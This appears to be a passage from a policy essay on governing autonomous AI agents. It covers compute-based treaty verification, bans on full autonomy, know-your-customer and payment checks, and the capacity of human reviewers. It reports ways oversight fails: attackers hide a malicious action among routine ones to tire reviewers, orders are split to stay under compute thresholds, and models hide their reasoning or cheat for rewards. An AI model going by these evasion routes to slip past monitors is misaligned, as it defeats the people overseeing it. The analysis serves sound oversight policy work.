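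In public statements, China supports human control of AI but resists arrangements that would keep it behind. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 calls for AI to remain under human control and for all countries to have an equal right to develop it. It also opposes exclusive blocs and the use of technological monopolies to disrupt other countries' supply chains. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation, and the government published an action plan that combined safety with wider access to the technology.

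China has been more specific about weapons. In November 2024 President Xi Jinping and President Biden affirmed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. In a 2018 paper for the UN weapons talks, China described unacceptable autonomous weapons as lethal systems that, among other things, act without any human intervention and cannot be stopped once started. China supported banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, but its narrow definition would not cover most drones. A ban on use would also still allow development.

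None of these statements accepts a limit on the capability of China's own models. Chinese leaders could reasonably see such a limit as a way to preserve an American lead. A developer that is behind may gain less from mutual restraint than one that is ahead. If B is behind and its payoff from mutual restraint in the payoff table falls from 6 to 3, it gains 5 instead of 2 by cheating, so deterring it requires a larger expected penalty.

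Amodei's plan has this difficulty because it combines talks with China and continued export controls on chips. The controls make Chinese developers easier to restrain, but they also give China a reason to distrust the talks. The two governments have at least taken steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomes in his November essay. A hotline could keep one country from mistaking the other's accident for an attack, but it wouldn't limit what either country builds.

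### Verification through chips and inspections

In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published one of the most detailed draft treaties, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under it, members of a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 calculations, about a twentieth of what outsiders estimate GPT-4 used, and monitor runs between 10^22 and 10^24. They could keep using existing AI systems.

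Verification would start with the chips. Few factories can make advanced ones, so inspectors could record each chip as it leaves the factory and track it to a registered data center. The draft would require monitoring of any cluster with more computing power than sixteen H100s, an Nvidia AI chip introduced in 2022. At 40% of their theoretical speed, sixteen H100s would take about five years to perform 10^24 calculations, so a small unregistered cluster could not easily break the main limit.

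Inspectors would then have to find out what the registered chips are doing, which satellite images and electricity records cannot show. The operator could log its work, and inspectors could rerun a random sample of it. If forbidden training takes up 1% of the computing time, a sample of 300 short stretches has a 95% chance of including at least one forbidden stretch. This works only if the operator has declared all its chips and the inspectors can recognise forbidden work. These checks might also expose commercial or military secrets, which is a strong reason for states to refuse them.

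Interviews and whistleblower protections could help uncover some violations that technical monitoring doesn't detect, because a secret project needs engineers and any of them might report it. The draft agreement would also let members act against any state that is trying to build superintelligence, including one that hasn't signed, but a false accusation could then start a serious conflict.

The scheme becomes weaker as smaller systems grow more capable. Suppose a dangerous ability needs a training run of 10^26 calculations today, and better algorithms cut the requirement to a third every year. In a little over four years, a run small enough to escape the draft's ban would be sufficient. If automated research cut the requirement to a tenth every year, this would take two years. The draft therefore also restricts research that leads towards superintelligence, but new ideas are much harder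 to detect than data centers. The draft acknowledges that new methods could undermine the agreement and that governments do not yet have the political will to adopt it.

Another gap is that limits on training would affect future models but not those that developers have already published. Amazon Ergo, for example, would fit on about fourteen H100s, a cluster too small to be monitored under the draft, and its users could give it as much autonomy as they liked.

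### Capture, lost leads and concentrated power

Some critics suspect that companies asking for rules want to protect their own position. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the rules would serve the companies they were supposed to control. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that competition encourages recklessness and that regulation can change incentives, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. Karpf notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei proposed slowing it.

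Whether a rule favours the leaders depends on its design. An annual audit that costs $20 million is a small expense for a company with $20 billion in revenue but ruinous for one with $50 million. A common ceiling on capability favours the companies behind, because it stops the leader first and lets the others catch up. Critics can therefore judge a proposal by whom it would restrain, even if they distrust the people who wrote it. Martin adds that financial incentives work against a slowdown. AI shares fell in the week after Amodei's September essay, and both Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to go public.

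The opposite worry is that a ceiling would let rivals catch up. Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI and should not make it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up. On one measure, the best Chinese open-weight model is only about three months behind, so a 60-to-90-day wait that bound only American companies could use up most of the lead. The loss would probably be smaller, because the wait applies only before a much stronger model helps build the next one, and chip controls would continue. The objection is still strong against a long slowdown without China, but much weaker if China joins and inspectors can verify compliance.

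An agreement could also concentrate power, which Altman and Brockman themselves say competition helps to prevent. If only a few licensed companies may train the most capable models, they and their governments gain influence over everybody who depends on those models, and inspectors gain access to valuable secrets. An unrestrained race could concentrate power too, by giving one winner a decisive lead. But the features that make an agreement enforceable, such as few developers, registered chips and intrusive inspections, also make it easier for a government to misuse. Dividing control over inspections among several states would reduce that danger, but it would also give each state a chance to obstruct them.

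## What the answer means for bans, monitoring and human oversight

A rule that stops most but not all groups from building fully autonomous AI can still prevent a great deal of harm. It prevents more if the harm grows with the number of these systems than if the first one causes most of it.

### Fewer systems, or none

Suppose 50 groups each have an independent 5% chance of deploying a fully autonomous system this year, and a new law cuts that chance to 1%. The chance that at least one group goes ahead falls from 92% to 39%, and the expected number of systems falls from 2.5 to 0.5. What the law achieves depends on what the systems would do:

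| Effect of the systems | Before the law | After the law | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each causes $10 million in damage | $25 million expected | $5 million expected | 80% |
| Each has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe | 22% chance of catastrophe | 5% | 78% |
| Each is certain to cause a catastrophe | 92% chance of catastrophe | 39% | 57% |

If the agents mostly send spam or commit small frauds, the law removes four-fifths of the damage, and it hardly matters that somebody may still deploy one. But if any single system would be catastrophic, a 39% chance of deployment is still intolerable. At 1% per group per year, that chance would grow to 92% after five years, so the law would only delay deployment.

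The middle row matters most for policy. Having fewer systems reduces even the risk of catastrophe almost proportionally, as long as most of them are harmless. Partial measures look futile only if nearly every release would be a disaster, and nothing about today's agents suggests that.

Governments are most likely to succeed at preventing systems that only a leading developer has the resources to build. They can delay the spread of capabilities those developers already have, though open-weight models currently catch up within months. When a hobbyist or an ordinary business can run a fully autonomous agent, governments can realistically aim only to keep such agents rare and limit the damage they do.

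### The case for a ban

Mitchell and colleagues argue that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents. They listed the benefits and risks of agents for fourteen values, including safety, privacy and efficiency, and concluded that the risks to people increase as users give up control. Their most specific argument is about security. When developers write all the functions an agent can use, they can block it from contacting outside servers, but an agent that writes and runs its own code may find a way around the block.

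In 1980, American computers falsely reported that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared the warning systems and discovered the error. The case strongly supports human control of nuclear weapons, but it offers little evidence about an agent whose worst mistake would be a bad purchase order.

Mitchell and colleagues found "no clear benefit" in full autonomy, although they say agents can become more helpful and efficient as they become more autonomous. Their position therefore depends on semi-autonomous agents providing most of the same benefits. That is plausible when a person can set limits in advance, but less so when an agent is only useful if it can act without waiting for a person. Some supporters of full autonomy hope it would lead to artificial general intelligence, which could help end hunger or climate change.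 Mitchell and colleagues reply that even such a system should leave people some control.

Adewumi and colleagues offer twelve arguments against full autonomy and answer six counterarguments. The hardest counterargument to answer is that human involvement slows progress. They reply that without this involvement, people would become redundant and lose their sense of worth. That loss is a real cost, but it is a weak reason to delay a patient's treatment by a year.

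They argue more convincingly against the claim that existing safety methods are sufficient. They cite a 95% reduction in harmful outputs from Anthropic's training method, but point out that this doesn't guarantee safety. If an agent's rate of harmful actions fell from one in 1,000 to one in 20,000, a company whose agents take a million actions a day would still have 50 harmful ones every day.

Two of the other counterarguments are more philosophical:

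- Some followers of Kant hold that a truly autonomous agent would be ethical. Adewumi and colleagues reply that people are autonomous and still wage wars. The reply also weakens their own case, because the overseers would be people too.
- Others say that AI can never be fully autonomous, because it could not rationally change its final goal. Adewumi and colleagues answer that reconsidering one's goals is a mark of intelligence. If the sceptics are right, a ban on systems that set their own goals is unnecessary, but it also costs nothing.

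Adewumi and colleagues reject any time limit on their position, since some of their arguments would never expire. But several of the faults they describe are technical problems that researchers may solve, such as models hiding their reasoning or cheating to earn rewards. A ban based on those faults should have a review date.

Neither paper explains how to stop a group that ignores a ban. A ban would still deter law-abiding groups, and it could let a hosting company close an agent's account before anyone gets hurt. But it would need to define clearly what it prohibits. Mitchell and colleagues want people to keep some control over every agent, but their definition of full autonomy covers only agents that run new code beyond preset limits. A ban using this definition would not cover an agent left unwatched for months inside a secure sandbox. Adewumi and colleagues leave each industry to decide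 what responsible oversight means, which would let companies set their own standards. A ban on running an agent that no identifiable person can stop would be narrower and easier to enforce.

### Aguirre's gate

Aguirre would allow most autonomous systems and most powerful ones, but prevent or strictly control those that are highly autonomous, general and capable all at once. The proposal has four parts:

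- Developers report the computation behind any model above 10^25 calculations in total, or 10^18 a second in use.
- Governments cap the total at 10^27 calculations and the speed at 10^20 a second.
- Everyone who builds or provides a system with all three properties is strictly liable for the harm it does, and executives may face criminal charges. Developers can avoid strict liability by showing that their system is weak, narrow, passive or reliably controllable.
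- Regulators license systems in tiers, and the most capable ones need safety guarantees before development begins.

Security features in the chips would help enforce the caps. For example, a chip could require new permission after a set amount of work, so a regulator could stop a model by withholding permission.

The liability rule addresses autonomy most directly, because it gives the owner of a capable general model a financial reason to keep a person in control. The caps mainly target superintelligence. By Aguirre's rough estimate, about 1,000 H100 chips can run models at 10^18 calculations a second, so the speed cap corresponds to about 100,000 chips. A large open-weight model can run on fourteen chips, which is far below the cap.

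Aguirre acknowledges that better algorithms and cheaper hardware would weaken the caps over time, as they would the training limits in the draft treaty.

Aguirre wants companies to build "Tool AI", which can be very powerful but stays under human control, instead of general autonomous systems. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a hundred-thousandth of the computation used for GPT-4, so a low cap would still allow some valuable tools. Aguirre admits that cures for diseases would take longer, but argues that people can always build more powerful systems later, whereas they may be unable to undo a disaster. The argument is strong if the harm would be permanent, though people who would die before the cures arrived would gain little from the delay.

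A more practical problem is that a customer can turn a tool into an agent. Aguirre concedes that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that nobody could easily make autonomous. Competition could produce the same result without any technical change. *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, a chapter of Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, describes a hypothetical executive whose AI gives such good advice that the human role shrinks to clicking "yes, go ahead". A law requiring companies to sell tools could not easily make users evaluate the advice before approving it.

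Aguirre's proposed rules have also become harder to impose since he published them in March 2025. Companies now sell general agents that do a day's skilled work, so the rules could affect products that already have paying customers.

### Preparing for agents that exist anyway

Qu and colleagues expect some self-sovereign agents to appear despite any prohibition. They suggest changing the environment the agents operate in, because the agents could move between hosts and countries. Cloud companies could watch for unusual patterns in automated server rental, websites could require proof that a user is human, and fully automated participants could face extra costs.

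Even a small charge could make an agent unprofitable. The blog-writing agent that Qu and colleagues describe would have had about 19 cents an hour left after paying for its model, so a charge of 20 cents an hour would have made it lose money. The same charge would burden supervised agents unless their owners could register for an exemption.

Proof of humanity is a weaker obstacle because agents can already hire people through online platforms, and a hired person can pass the check. Qu and colleagues also observe that suspended accounts and changing platform rules give developers a reason to build agents that depend less on any one platform. Blocking every agent could therefore encourage developers to build the kind that is hardest to stop.

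### Which groups each measure reaches

| Measure | Groups it reaches | Groups it misses | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on training | Owners of large data centers in participating countries | Users of models already published | Prevents or delays new capabilities |
| Safeguards on automated AI research | Leading laboratories | Secret projects and thieves | Prevents or delays loss of control inside a laboratory |
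| Monitoring by model developers | Customers of closed models | Users of open-weight models | Finds and stops individual agents |
| Checks by cloud companies | Customers who rent many chips | Owners of chips and customers who split their orders | Makes agents rarer |
| Payment checks and agent identification | Agents that deal with regulated businesses | Agents that trade only outside them | Makes agents rarer |
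| Stronger general defences | Attackers of every kind | Harms that need no attack | Limits the damage |

Companies can start putting safeguards on automated research themselves, whereas limits on training require inspections that only governments can arrange. Clymer and colleagues recommend limits on the computing power each experiment may use, and a plan for restricting or shutting down agents that behave suspiciously. They also say that developers shouldn't let AI systems judge safety evidence unless they have a compelling reason to trust them. Governments could test the models that laboratories use internally and interview technical staff, but might need new legal powers to intervene quickly. An international group of scientists has called for a rule that no AI may improve itself without explicit human approval and help, though Clymer and colleagues point out that the criteria for meaningful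 approval remain unclear.

Once customers are using a model, its developer sees only part of what their agents do. Anthropic recommends more monitoring at this stage, but admits it has no reliable way to link separate requests from a customer's software into one session. Requests to look up an address, write a letter and make a payment can each seem harmless, even if together they amount to fraud.

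Employers have a similar problem with agents that staff install without permission. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) presents a program for finding these agents and warns that an agent can itself install software and schedule tasks. The program is not meant to find agents deliberately hidden by an employee who has full control of the computer.

Cloud companies can check customers before an agent starts and, according to *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026), can also keep records and enforce rules. "Know your customer" rules, which banks use against money laundering, would rely on these abilities. Under the version in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), cloud companies would verify the identity of large customers, log their use and refuse large amounts of computing power to anyone unverified.

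A customer could avoid the threshold by dividing the work among several companies or countries, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes. The right threshold also depends on what the rule is meant to detect. Running the agent on fourteen chips for a month uses about 10,000 chip-hours, while a training run on 20,000 chips for 100 days uses 48 million, so a threshold set to detect the training run would miss the agent.

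A much lower threshold would cover thousands of ordinary businesses. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) reports objections that customer checks conflict with privacy rules, as well as doubts about whether monitoring on the necessary scale would be legal or commercially viable. Financial checks may therefore work better than chip controls for small agents.

*Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) proposes "Know Your Agent" checks for businesses that let agents pay. The business would record who is legally responsible for the agent, which model it uses, how much it may spend and how to withdraw its authority. An anonymous agent could still use cryptocurrency with sellers who don't run these checks, but it would have fewer customers and suppliers.

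General defences work even if nobody knows who launched the agent. Aguirre suggests a national programme that uses AI to rewrite existing software so that people can verify its security. This would also protect against human hackers, so it would be worth doing even if autonomous agents never became common. It would do much less against an agent that persuades people to send it money.

### Approving every action or being able to intervene

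None of these measures settles what the supervisor of an ordinary agent should do. Approving every action takes a lot of staff. Suppose an agent takes 100 actions an hour and a reviewer spends 30 seconds on each. The reviews take 50 minutes of every hour, so the agent needs a full-time reviewer. If it runs day and night, it needs at least five people working 40-hour weeks.

In Anthropic's sample, only 0.8% of actions looked irreversible. A reviewer who checked only those, for two minutes each, would spend less than two minutes an hour on each agent and could cover about thirty agents. The time saved depends on software correctly identifying irreversible actions.

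Supervising agents by intervening when something goes wrong takes fewer people, but they have to act quickly. If a supervisor needs two minutes to notice a mistake and stop the agent, an agent that takes 100 actions an hour will take about three more in that time, and one that takes ten actions a second will take 1,200. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that off-switches and rollbacks may fail against agents that act quickly, in new situations or irreversibly. A company can give supervisors more time by holding outgoing emails for ten minutes or large payments for a day, though this slows the agent. If the agent asks a supervisor only after an irreversible step, *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) calls the exchange "notification rather than control".

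Anthropic argues that laws should not require people to approve every action an agent takes, because doing so slows work without necessarily making it safer. It wants regulators to ask instead whether people can effectively monitor the agent and intervene. The company profits from agents that need fewer approvals, but there are independent reasons to agree with its position.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who gets tired. The reviewer catches every dangerous action up to a capacity of C reviews, and then becomes less reliable. After ℓ reviews, the chance of catching a dangerous action is:

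r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

A reviewer with a capacity of 25 makes no mistakes in the first 25 reviews but catches only a fifth of dangerous actions after 65 reviews. Turan combined this reviewer with an automatic guard that scored 125 actions by a coding agent and sent the riskier ones to the reviewer. The share of dangerous actions that got through was 57% when the guard sent all 125 actions and 42% when it sent the riskiest 64%.

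Attackers can also exploit reviewer fatigue. In the simulation, an attacker hid one malicious action behind 50 routine ones. If the guard sent 88% of routine actions for review, the attack succeeded 40% of the time. If it sent 26%, the reviewer stayed alert and the attack failed, although about 100 routine actions began to weaken this defence too.

These results depend on an assumed fatigue curve, and the high failure rates are partly due to a deliberately difficult set of actions. Turan also assumes that a fresh reviewer is perfect, whereas the Claude Code testers refused only about 17% of dangerous commands even early in a session. Asking people less often may prevent fatigue, but it won't help if they are inattentive from the start.

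A reviewer also needs the means to act. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists usable evidence, time to assess it, authority to intervene and a way to change the outcome. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) adds skill, willingness and, when several people share the job, coordination. A night-shift worker does not have enough authority if they see an agent emptying an account but have to wake a manager before stopping it.

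#### Keeping supervisors competent

Supervising AI may also weaken the skills people need to do it well. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, build on a 1983 paper in which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that the more an automated system does, the less practice its operators get, so they are least prepared when it fails. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi add that developers may train models on users' approvals. If tired users approve whatever sounds confident, the models may learn to write confident summaries that are easy to skim.

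They recommend several remedies:

- reviewers record their own judgement before they see the agent's recommendation;
- agents present related actions together, so that a reviewer can judge them as a whole;
- employers provide breaks, rotate staff and have them regularly do the work without AI;
- the person who approves an action does not benefit from its approval;
- employers plant known errors and give reviewers a rest or more training if they miss them.

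*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also recommends planting errors and making agents slow down or pause when reviewers have too much to read. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Amazon's agent platform can hand control back to a person, who can accept, reject or change a proposed action.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that people may not adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine only returns results for the user to judge, while an agent carries out a plan that the user has to follow as it unfolds. They also doubt that better explanations will be enough, because a tired reviewer may not read them. Much of their evidence comes from older kinds of automation and from chatbots, so the size of the effect on people who supervise agents is still uncertain.

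Users may dislike these remedies, and tests of reviewers' attention are a form of workplace surveillance. If only one company adopts the remedies, it also pays costs that its competitors avoid, which is a good reason to set a legal minimum. The law could require reviewers to catch a certain share of planted errors, instead of only requiring a person to be present. The tests would have to be fairly large, because a reviewer who catches 15 of 20 planted errors could have a true success rate from about 51% to 91%.

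### Does preparing for autonomy encourage it?

Preparation could make autonomous agents seem normal and weaken support for a ban. It could also encourage people to deploy them, since people may take more risks if they expect others to limit the damage. If better defences halve the harm from each agent, total harm falls unless the number of agents at least doubles. But if a single agent could cause a catastrophe that no defence would reduce, any increase in the number of agents would make that catastrophe more likely.

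Some measures are more likely than others to encourage people to launch autonomous agents. Payment systems and legal personality for agents help people do this because they make it easier for an agent to do business, while secure software and faster detection give no such help. Governments could reduce the risk by granting these privileges only to agents with a responsible owner and a working off-switch.

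Research on autonomous agents can have the same double effect of warning regulators and helping builders. Qu and colleagues say they analyse self-sovereign agents to assess the risks and do not recommend building them. But their paper sets out a design, compares ways to divide the profits and names services that accept cryptocurrency. Most of this was already public, so the paper probably gives a skilled builder little new help. A less skilled builder would gain more from having it in one place. Regulators could have learned about the danger from a less detailed account.
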